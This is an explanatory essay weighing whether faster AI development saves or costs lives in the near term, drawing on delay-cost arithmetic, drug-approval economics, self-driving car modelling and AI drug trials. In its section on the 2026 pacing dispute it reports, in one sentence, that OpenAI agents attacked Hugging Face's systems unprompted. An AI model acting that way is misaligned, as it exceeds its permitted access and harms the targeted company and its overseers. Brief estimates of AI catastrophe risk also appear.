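# Whether faster AI development saves lives on balance in the near term

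## What does it mean to say that slowing AI costs lives?

Some people who build, fund or write about AI argue that slowing its development costs lives. They reason that much more capable AI would cure diseases and make people richer, so each day of delay means deaths it would have prevented. Others expect AI to kill people through accidents, deliberate misuse, war, pollution and job losses, and in the worst case through a catastrophe that leaves few or no survivors. Both groups could be right, so the question is whether faster development saves more people over the next decade or so than it harms.

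The journalist Kelsey Piper made one of the strongest cases for speed in her 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*. She was responding to a man on Twitter who objected to calls for a moratorium on AI because people with terminal illnesses could not wait for it to end. Piper wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year bury a child under five. She argued that medicine has too few researchers, with only tens of thousands of them and dozens of useful problems in every field that nobody has time for. The computing power needed to train an AI that can do their work would also be enough to run a great many copies of it, so medicine could have hundreds of millions of researchers, each better than the best human. She concluded that anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200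 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

Piper still wanted developers to slow down, even though her grandparents were in their nineties and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She considered the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high, and expected that more time to understand what people were building would reduce it. She was also impatient with an argument common on her own side, that nobody should risk the world for trivial chatbots. She pointed out that the hopes and the fears both come from the belief that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans can and much more. An estimate is therefore inconsistent if it assumes very powerful AI when counting cures and weak AI when counting dangers.

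Others have made Piper's argument about preventable deaths without her caution. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He calls his position accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The word "murder" goes well beyond Piper because it treats a loss as a crime, as if a cure that does not yet exist had been taken from the patient. If failing to build a life-saving machine is murder, then building one that kills people is presumably at least as serious. A commentary in Fortune (2023) made roughly this reply, asking about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end.

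### Four premises

To get from 150,000 deaths a day to a verdict on slowing AI, one has to accept four separate things:

1. AI will bring large gains in health and income.
2. Those gains will arrive sooner if the most capable AI arrives sooner.
3. Hurrying loses nothing of comparable size.
4. The people who gain are the ones whose interests count.

Piper more or less accepts every claim on this list except that hurrying causes no comparable loss, and rejecting that claim is enough to reverse her conclusion.

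Many people who disagree about how fast AI should be developed agree that its benefits will be large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and wants a slowdown, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, with the rest going to everyone else. Because Amodei sells AI and Andreessen invests in technology companies, their claims should be checked against measurements. The death count includes deaths from all causes at all ages, so it is an upper limit on the lives a day's delay could cost. A delay would cost that many lives only if AI would eventually prevent nearly all of those deaths and if a day lost at the start pushed every later cure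 back by a full day.

Preventing a death means postponing it, and the length of the delay matters, so health economists count life-years. One life-year is one year of life for one person. At Piper's rate, roughly 55 million people die each year, including the five million small children she cites, about one in eleven of the total. If each of those children would otherwise have lived another seventy years, their deaths amount to 350 million lost life-years, whereas curing a ninety-year-old of a fatal illness may add three or four. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, weights a life-year by how good the person's health is, from 1 for full health down to 0 for a state no better than death, so ten years at a weight of 0.6 count as six QALYs. Analysts can use QALYs to compare a drug that relieves pain with one that prevents heart attacks.

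Developing AI faster may not bring its benefits sooner. Acceleration means that developers build or release more capable systems earlier, and its value depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that an AI finds a drug in 2030 that human researchers would have found in 2035. The AI deserves credit only for the patients the drug helps in those five years. Likewise, if one company slows down while its rivals carry on, the world may lose very little time. David Bellamy, a scientist at an AI institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. On that estimate, followers could match today's best models within about six months even if the two leaders stood still.

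The effect on lives also depends on which AI is slowed. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Narrow AI means a system for one kind of task, such as reading mammograms or predicting the shapes of proteins. A limit on frontier models need not affect a system that reads mammograms. Piper's argument is about frontier AI, since her automated researchers have to be good at everything a scientist does. The driving systems that would prevent Andreessen's car crashes are much closer to narrow AI. The Fortune commentary also made this point, and questioned whether anyone was seriously asking to slow AI in science and medicine.

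Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first use to the people it could help, also takes time. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei expects AI as capable as humans within two years, but expects it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because societies absorb new tools slowly. Diffusion is slower still in medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulators. He thinks that more effective drugs could be tested in smaller and cheaper trials, but also that AI will "simply jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it.

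The near term here means roughly the next ten years, and developing a drug takes up most of that time. At the present pace, a drug candidate that enters the pipeline in 2027 would reach patients in 2034 or 2035, and one that enters in 2030 would arrive after the ten years are over. Some arguments depend on a longer period, the lifetimes of people now alive. A thirty-year-old may live another fifty years, and a year's delay in frontier AI could determine whether a cure reaches them in time or make no difference, depending on when they fall ill.

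Most of the disagreement is over the premise that hurrying causes no comparable loss. The losses can be roughly compared using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a death or a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a little over eight billion people alive, 55 million deaths a year make an average hazard rate of about 0.7% a year. A catastrophe with a 0.7% chance of killing everybody in the coming year would therefore cause about as many expected deaths in that year as all present causes put together. More expected life-years would be lost, because the catastrophe would kill the young along with the old.

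Some people inside the companies put the danger above that threshold. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, gave odds of more than 10% that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said 70% if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% is a hazard rate of about 1% a year. These numbers are judgements by informed and worried people, not measurements, and others in the field would give far lower ones.

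A large risk of disaster would still not be enough on its own to justify delay. If the risk were fixed, waiting would do little more than postpone it while people went on dying of other causes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues instead that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how well societies govern it. The case for slowing down therefore depends on developers using the extra time to make the technology safer. If they would not, the accelerationists have a much stronger argument, at least for people now alive.

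Whether an earlier cure is worth a greater risk of catastrophe depends partly on whose interests count. A man of eighty with a failing heart may accept a good deal of risk for an earlier cure, while his granddaughter, who has more time to wait, may not. If the interests of people not yet born also count, human extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered only people alive today, asking how much risk they should accept for an earlier superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive work. Everyone bears the risk of hurrying, but the cures may well go to those who can pay.

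### The dispute over pacing in 2026

The argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He seems to value medical progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He asked for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Under his version of pacing, companies could keep training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it was. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

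At Piper's rate, between 55 and 110 million people will die during an extra year or two, and the share of them that AI could have saved is disputed. Amodei judges a delay by how useful the time would be. He saw little sense in the pause that an open letter called for in 2023, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks today's models can teach them a great deal. Piper favoured caution in 2023 because people needed time to understand what they were building, so on this point she and Amodei disagreed about timing then but no longer do.

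Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He also promised to admit independent evaluators. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay too.

President Trump refused, calling the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", according to The Week. His reason, also reported in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), was that "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned that rushing to regulate would mean losing the race to China. The refusal was not total, since by November Amodei could point to a White House accord that encouraged outside evaluators across the industry and to a hotline with China for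 reporting incidents.

China raised a different objection. Amodei had called for both a slowdown and keeping advanced chips out of China, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. His remarks in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) do not address how fast AI should be developed. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

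Little of the opposition to pacing was about saving lives. The critics who spoke to NPR worried about market power and China, and nobody in that report argued that patients would die. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of a few large laboratories. Four consumers had sued over the harm to their paid subscriptions.

The older form of the claim that slowing AI costs lives appeared on internet forums, where people argued about how long a slowdown would last. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". On this view, progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to raise again, so a pause probably means an AI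 winter, a long slump in funding and interest. Katja Grace (2026) doubts this in *Live disagreements with people around me*. If the technology is so good, she writes, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he never gets warm again.

The count of lives depends heavily on the length of the delay. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that a year or two is nowhere near enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. At Piper's rate, about 550 million people would die in ten years, and even a small preventable share of those deaths would be a very large number. Amodei calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".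 On whether a paused industry would start again, Grace discusses what people would want and wolajacy discusses what investors would pay for, and both may be right. The demand for cures would then survive a pause, but the money might take years to return, and a delay that governments planned as one year could become several.

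## How is the cost of a delay calculated?

New treatments start with a few patients and reach more over the years, so the number of deaths AI prevents each year should start near zero and climb. If AI arrives a year late, this curve moves a year to the right. While the effect is still growing, the delayed curve is always lower, and the area between the two curves is the number of deaths the delay causes. The simplest estimate, the number of people who die each day multiplied by the number of days of delay, is much too high because AI's effect grows gradually.

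The calculation also needs a death count. Piper used 150,000 deaths a day, which matches the 55 million deaths for 2019 in Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally*. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses 170,000, which is closer to the present rate. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, kept up to date) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu expect the number to keep rising in the coming decades as the world's population ages.

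### An illustrative example

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of deaths AI prevents rises evenly from 0 to 10% over ten years, and that deaths would otherwise stay constant. AI then prevents an average of 5% of the decade's 620 million deaths, or 31 million. If AI comes a year late, it prevents no deaths in the first year and only 9% by the end of the tenth, so the total falls to about 25 million. The delay therefore leads to about 5.9 million more deaths over the ten years, less than a tenth of the 62 million found by multiplying daily deaths by the length of the delay.

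There is a shortcut. The two curves have the same shape, so within the ten years the delayed curve contains everything in the original except its last year. In symbols:

$$\text{cost} = D\int_0^T \left[p(t)-p(t-d)\right]dt = D\int_{T-d}^{T} p(t)\,dt$$

Here $D$ is the number of deaths per year, $p(t)$ is the share of them that an undelayed AI would prevent after $t$ years (zero before it arrives), $d$ is the length of the delay, and $T$ is the number of years counted. In the example, AI would have prevented an average of 9.5% of the 62 million deaths in year ten, or 5.9 million.

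If the effect instead starts only in year five and rises at the same rate, reaching 5% by the end of the ten years, a one-year delay leads to about 2.8 million more deaths within that period. If the effect goes on to reach 10% and stays there, a one-year delay eventually leads to 6.2 million more deaths, whether the rise begins now or in year five. With the later start, more than half of those deaths occur after the ten years. The long-run total is the number of deaths per year, times the share AI ends up preventing, times the years of delay, so a figure of 62 million for a one-year delay assumes that AI eventually prevents every death.

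### What shapes the curve

The estimate depends most on the share of deaths that AI could prevent, which nobody can measure yet. Even 10% would be a large effect. Cancers caused 18% of deaths in 2019, according to Our World in Data, so AI would have to prevent more than half of all cancer deaths worldwide to reach 10% through cancer alone. Someone who shares Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases within ten years would assume a much faster rise. If the share rose to 50% over the decade, a year's delay would lead to about 29 million more deaths in that time.

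The lag from discovery to patient determines when the curve rises above zero. Because trials and review take seven or eight years, the version that starts in year five is probably more accurate for new drugs, and may even start too early. Uptake after approval also takes time. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman compared how quickly American hospitals and ordinary patients took up drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962. A year after launch, the new drugs had about 14% of sales outside hospitals and under 6% inside them. By the fourth year their share in hospitals had doubled to about 12%, nearly the same as outside. Peltzman suspected that hospitals feared publicity if a drug went wrong, or that their committees were slow.

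Reach is the share of the people a treatment could help who actually get it, and it scales the curve. If a cure reaches half of them because the rest can't afford it or live too far from a clinic, it prevents half as many deaths as it would if everyone got it, and a delay leads to half as many extra deaths.

It is harder to estimate how much a delay in frontier AI would delay treatments. If hospitals and companies already have more promising drugs than they can afford to test, a year without better frontier models may hardly change what reaches patients. If medicine lacks good ideas, as Piper believes, treatments may arrive a full year later. The table changes these inputs one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

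| Illustrative assumption | Deaths that a one-year delay costs within ten years |
|---|---|
| AI's effect rises from 0 to 10% over ten years | 5.9 million |
| The rise starts only in year five | 2.8 million |
| Only half of the delay passes on to treatments | 1.5 million |
| Treatments reach half as many people | 0.7 million |

The figure in the last row is still a very large number of people, but it is about one-ninetieth of 62 million, and none of the assumptions behind it is extreme.

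All these totals count deaths. The number of life-years lost also depends on how much longer each person would have lived without the delay. If each of the 5.9 million people in the first row would have gained three years, the loss is about 18 million life-years. If each would have gained forty years, the loss is 236 million. A gain of three years is plausible for treatments that mostly help the very old, and a gain of forty for treatments that mostly help children and young adults.

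### What economists found about slow drug approval

Economists have made such calculations about drugs since the 1970s. They use the term "drug lag" for the time patients wait for new medicines because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands more evidence or takes longer to decide. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused deformities in babies in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decision.

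To measure the law's effect, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have launched without it. He built a model in which the number of new drugs depends on the size of the market, fitted it to the years from 1948 to 1962, and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new chemical compounds a year after the law, but companies launched about 16. He attributed the whole difference to the law. Fifteen years of data is limited support for that conclusion, and the thalidomide scandal might have made companies more cautious even without new rules. He also had evidence from a comparison with Britain. American companies launched slightly more new drugs than British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many between 1966 and 1971.

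Peltzman then valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they would have paid. One year's missing drugs would have given buyers $42 million of surplus every year from then on. Peltzman discounted future benefits by about 10% a year, which made the total worth $420 million. After allowing for buyers who overrate a new drug at first, he settled on a loss of $300–400 million a year. Most of this loss comes from drugs that never appeared, so in the terms used above, his curve is lower as well as later.

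He weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that did not work. Sales of the older drugs had held up well after four years, so he concluded that buyers had wasted very little. A deliberately pessimistic reading of the American Medical Association's drug evaluations gave a saving of up to $139 million a year, or $56 million if patients gradually gave up on useless drugs. He added a cost of about $50 million a year because established drugs faced less competition. The net effect on consumers was like a 5–10% tax on their spending on prescription drugs.

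This sum is in dollars, not lives, and Peltzman left drug safety out of the 1973 paper. He included it in a larger study, which was summarized that year in *Drug Regulations*, an article in Reason magazine. He compared a "typical" delayed innovation, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, with a "typical" drug disaster, such as thalidomide. Delaying the innovation would cost about $1 billion, and preventing the disaster through two more years of testing would save about $100 million. At those values, the law would have to prevent ten disasters for every such innovation it delayed to break even. Peltzman gave no annual total because these events are too rare to predict. It is also unclear how much the 1962 law helps prevent another thalidomide, since the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the previous law.

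Peltzman could estimate the cost of a drug disaster because a bad drug harms the people who take it, or their children, and then doctors stop prescribing it. The AI catastrophe that Piper and Amodei fear has no similar limit, so an estimate that counted only the kinds of harm seen in drug regulation would leave out the largest harm in dispute.

Later economists studied the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA reviews their applications faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) proposed a method for weighing that speed against safety, and Philipson and Sun summarise the results. Faster reviews raised the combined gains of patients and companies by $18–31 billion. The cost of reduced drug safety was at most $5.6–16.6 billion, though it might be higher for drugs that reviewers approve in a hurry to meet a deadline.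 Even the smallest gain exceeds the largest safety cost, but only by $1.4 billion.

The strongest recent case for speed is the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, its net benefits were unprecedented because the vaccines both improved health and changed the course of the economy. Conditions were unusually favourable to speed because people were already dying of the disease and a vaccine was nearly ready, so most of the time regulators saved turned into earlier vaccination. A frontier AI model is many more steps away from patients than a finished vaccine.

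### Self-driving cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND estimated deaths directly. They compared how many Americans would die if regulators let people buy self-driving cars only 10% safer than the average human driver with how many would die if regulators waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Their model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), accounts for how widely the cars spread, how much they change the amount people drive, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them.

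RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND ran. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They are about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after forty years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more and adopt them faster, so they cover 80% of miles after thirty years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

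The twenty-year delay therefore results in about 520,000 additional deaths. Multiplying the roughly 37,000 US road deaths in 2016 by twenty would give 740,000, and more if deaths grew with traffic, as they do in this scenario. This simple multiplication is less wrong here than it was for medicine because such a large share of road deaths is preventable. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would prevent roughly 72% of them.

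Kalra and Groves's result depends heavily on how the cars become safe. They argue that the software improves mainly through experience on real roads, so waiting also delays the improvement that would save lives. Waiting saves nearly as many lives only if the cars can improve quickly without many people using them, which Kalra and Groves find implausible. Selling the cars early saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they tried over the first fifteen years, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported, and in all of them over thirty years. Amodei's case for pacing depends on something closer to the opposite, that developers can use the extra time to make AI safer before they release it.

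Kalra and Groves compared total road deaths under each policy, so their count includes people killed by self-driving cars. They left out what would happen if terrorists hacked the cars and used them as weapons, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the cars should probably be launched when they are somewhere between barely better than a human driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles and said that he had no influence on the report.

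Kalra and Groves assumed that the first cars in the early-launch scenario would already be safer than the average driver, so from the first day, each mile the cars drive in place of a person saves lives on average. When the report came out, there was no accepted way to check whether a particular car met that standard, and Kalra said that finding one was the next problem to solve.

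## How much has AI sped up drug discovery so far?

A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein that scientists believe helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, adjust it until it is potent and safe enough, and test it in cells and animals. If it passes, it becomes a drug candidate and goes through three phases of human trials, and then a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. The process can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures quoted in Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). About six of those years usually pass before the first human trial, according to CNA's *Takeda deepens AI drug discovery push with $1.7 billion Iambic deal*.

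The trial figures below are from the FDA, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which follows drugs made with the help of AI.

| Stage | Question | Typical time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule, animal tests | Is there a molecule worth trying in people? | About six years | Most projects stop here |
| Phase I, 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
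| Phase II, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to two years | About 33% |
| Phase III, 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | One to four years | 25–30% |

At these rates, of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 70 reach Phase II, 23 reach Phase III and six or seven get through all three phases. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that fewer than 5% of cancer drugs do so. The trials take 10.8 years on average and cost $671 million, including the cost of failed programmes and of capital.

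Companies use AI mostly before clinical trials begin. It can suggest drug targets, design new molecules or search libraries of existing ones, and predict how a molecule will behave in the body. It does much less during trials. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*).

The early stages seem to have become faster in some projects. Singh says that one lung drug, rentosertib, took 18 months to get from target to candidate, instead of the three to four years conventional methods would have needed. Iambic, a company that combines AI predictions with automated laboratories, says it can cut the six years before trials to less than two. If every company could do that, and trials and review still took seven or eight years, a project started today would reach patients in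 nine or ten years instead of thirteen or fourteen. That would only just fall within the near term. The comparison also favors AI, because it sets a company's own account of its best projects against an industry average.

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

Getting drugs to trials faster matters less if they fail there as often as other drugs. The best-known count is from 2024, when Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that they found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with a Phase I result, 21 (about 87%) had succeeded. Of the ten with a Phase II result, four had succeeded, about the usual rate for the industry.

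These numbers are small, so the success rates are uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for 21 Phase I successes out of 24 runs from about 68% to 97%. The AI drugs look clearly better than the historical Phase I rate of 40–65% that Jayatunga and colleagues used for comparison, but their advantage over the FDA's 70% could be partly luck. For four Phase II successes out of ten, the interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which is consistent with AI having halved the success rate or nearly doubled it.

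It would make sense for AI to help more in Phase I than in Phase II. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the 2024 figures that AI has become good at making molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but does not yet reduce the uncertainty about whether a given target is worth pursuing.

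Bender and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also describes. Most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The high Phase I rate would then come partly from choosing easier projects. Separating the two explanations would require comparing AI drugs with conventional drugs aimed at the same targets, which the 2024 count does not do.

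Later assessments are no more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes an analysis in which AI-assisted compounds moved through trials at rates similar to those of conventional ones. In July 2026, Bilodeau wrote that few AI drugs had reached trials and that the Phase I advantage might not last.

If the Phase I success rate rose from 70% to 87% and nothing else changed, about eight of every 100 drugs would get through all three phases instead of six or seven. If the Phase II rate doubled instead, about 13 would. Most of the possible gain therefore lies in choosing better targets, where AI has achieved the least so far.

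### Drugs that failed

Several of the best-known early AI drug candidates have failed. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion, one of the largest AI drug companies, reported that its drug REC-994 had limited efficacy, and the result contributed to a restructuring of its pipeline. The same review reports that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type did not work well, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but it did not get past an early trial.

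More than nine in ten drugs fail in trials, so a handful of failures is weak evidence about AI. Some of the failures had little to do with the molecule. A company dropped DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, after Phase I even though it had looked safe, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies also end programmes because of competitors or business strategy. The failures do show that drugs developed quickly in the early stages still face the usual risks.

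The companies' partners seem cautious about whether the drugs will succeed. Singh reports that AI drug partnerships announced in 2025 had a headline value of more than $15 billion, but that in several of the largest the upfront payment was only 2% of the headline figure. The rest is paid only if the drugs reach milestones that most drugs never reach.

### Rentosertib

The clearest success for AI is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is usually fatal. Generative AI proposed both the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, so Bender's objection about easy targets does not apply here.

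*Redefining drug discovery* reports that in the Phase IIa trial, Insilico gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for twelve weeks at 21 sites in China. Lung capacity, measured as the amount of air a patient could force out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. Higher doses also had larger effects than lower ones, which makes a chance result less likely.

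The trial was small, with 71 people divided among a placebo group and several doses, and twelve weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years. It also measured breathing, not survival. A larger Phase III trial should give better evidence. AIAIAI.FYI reports that its first patient took the drug in September 2026, and that it will follow about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year. The main results should come in October 2029. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial, in 2029 or 2030, if everything goes well.

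AI saved perhaps two years at the start of the TNIK drug's development, but the drug will still have spent most of the 2020s in testing. If it does extend lives, AI could have saved more than two years, because researchers might not have thought of targeting TNIK for a long time without it.

### Zasocitinib

The drug closest to American approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, and AI's part in it is much less clear. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug and sold it to Takeda in 2022 for $4 billion upfront.

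Zasocitinib did well in two Phase III psoriasis trials, which enrolled 1,801 patients in total (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*). After 16 weeks, 61% of patients on the drug in one trial and 52% in the other had improved by at least 90% on a standard scale (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). The figures were 4–5% on placebo and 16–17% on apremilast, an older pill. Takeda says the FDA will decide in the first quarter of 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib.

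The press has called zasocitinib an AI drug, as in BioSpace's headline *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, but Nimbus, which discovered it, does not. Nimbus's chemists used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and had picked out zasocitinib by 2020. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, has said he would not call it the first approved AI drug. The drug's target was not new, and BMS already sells Sotyktu, which blocks the same target. In the trial BioSpace reported, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients, more than two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu.

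That benefits patients, but psoriasis rarely kills anyone, so the gain will be far larger in QALYs than in deaths prevented. It is also little evidence about frontier AI, because Nimbus found the compound two years before ChatGPT came out, using methods that count as narrow AI. A slowdown in frontier models would not have affected those methods.

Another candidate, Generate Biomedicines' antibody for severe asthma, is in two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people. The company expects results in late 2028 or early 2029. It says it "optimized" the antibody with AI, which is a weaker claim than having discovered it with AI.

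### Has any AI-discovered drug been approved?

As of November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In September 2026, however, Westlake University announced that China's regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults, which the university called China's first AI-assisted innovative drug.

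AI helped develop a drug approved in China, but it did not do the whole job. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* explains that the team began with a library of 49 billion compounds, each carrying a DNA tag so that chemists can test enormous numbers at once. Screening left more than 100 promising compounds. Making and testing all of them would have taken a lot of work, so the team used an AI model to pick nine, and six of those were highly active. AI then helped improve the chosen molecule over the next two years. Getting from finding the candidate to finishing the trials took three and a half years.

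That is very fast, but trials of a short infection can finish sooner than trials of a slow disease like lung fibrosis, and many teams were already pursuing the target, an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Huang Jing, a professor on the Westlake team, told Liu (2026), in the Chinese-language article *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, that AI already saves money and time but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole. She said developers tend to use it for one step of a long process, such as improving a known compound for a known target.

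Whether AI has produced an approved drug therefore depends on how "AI-discovered" is defined, and there is no agreed standard. The 2024 count included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases and drugs that people had designed for targets AI had suggested. Mprosevir probably qualifies under that broad definition. If AI must have found both the target and the molecule, the most advanced example is rentosertib, which is years from approval. Companies also have a reason to use the label generously while it attracts investors, and they report most of the timelines and early results themselves.

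### AlphaFold

The number of approved drugs may understate AI's contribution, because some of the most useful AI systems are research tools that don't produce drugs. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised this work.

A drug usually works by fitting into part of a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design one. Tom Miller, Iambic's chief executive, compared working without the shape to "trying to make a sculpture in the dark". Finding a shape by experiment can be slow, and for some proteins nobody has managed it. With AlphaFold, a researcher can get a good prediction without an experiment.

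It is hard to say how many medicines AlphaFold has brought forward. Its predictions became widely available in 2021, and a project that started from one that year and took the usual six years to reach trials would begin Phase I in 2027 and reach patients in the mid-2030s. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much AlphaFold had helped, since a predicted shape is one input among many and nobody will have developed the same drug without it for comparison. Knowing a target's shape also matters less when the main uncertainty is whether hitting the target will help patients at all, and most drugs fail because it doesn't.

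AlphaFold's success may also be hard to repeat elsewhere in medicine. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to narrow, specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. Researchers have no comparable record of which drug targets matter in patients, and more trials would be the obvious way to build one.

### General-purpose models and the enzyme dispute

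For frontier AI to speed up medicine in the way Piper described, general-purpose models will have to do research themselves. Large AI companies now sell them for this purpose. Anthropic has Claude Science, OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind and Google DeepMind has Co-Scientist.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude rewrote more than 30 open-source models for predicting and designing biological molecules in just under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. These are Anthropic's own measurements. If they hold up, a frontier model has made narrow tools faster for everyone who uses them, and this is one way that slowing frontier AI could also slow medicine. But faster predictions shorten only the early part of drug development.

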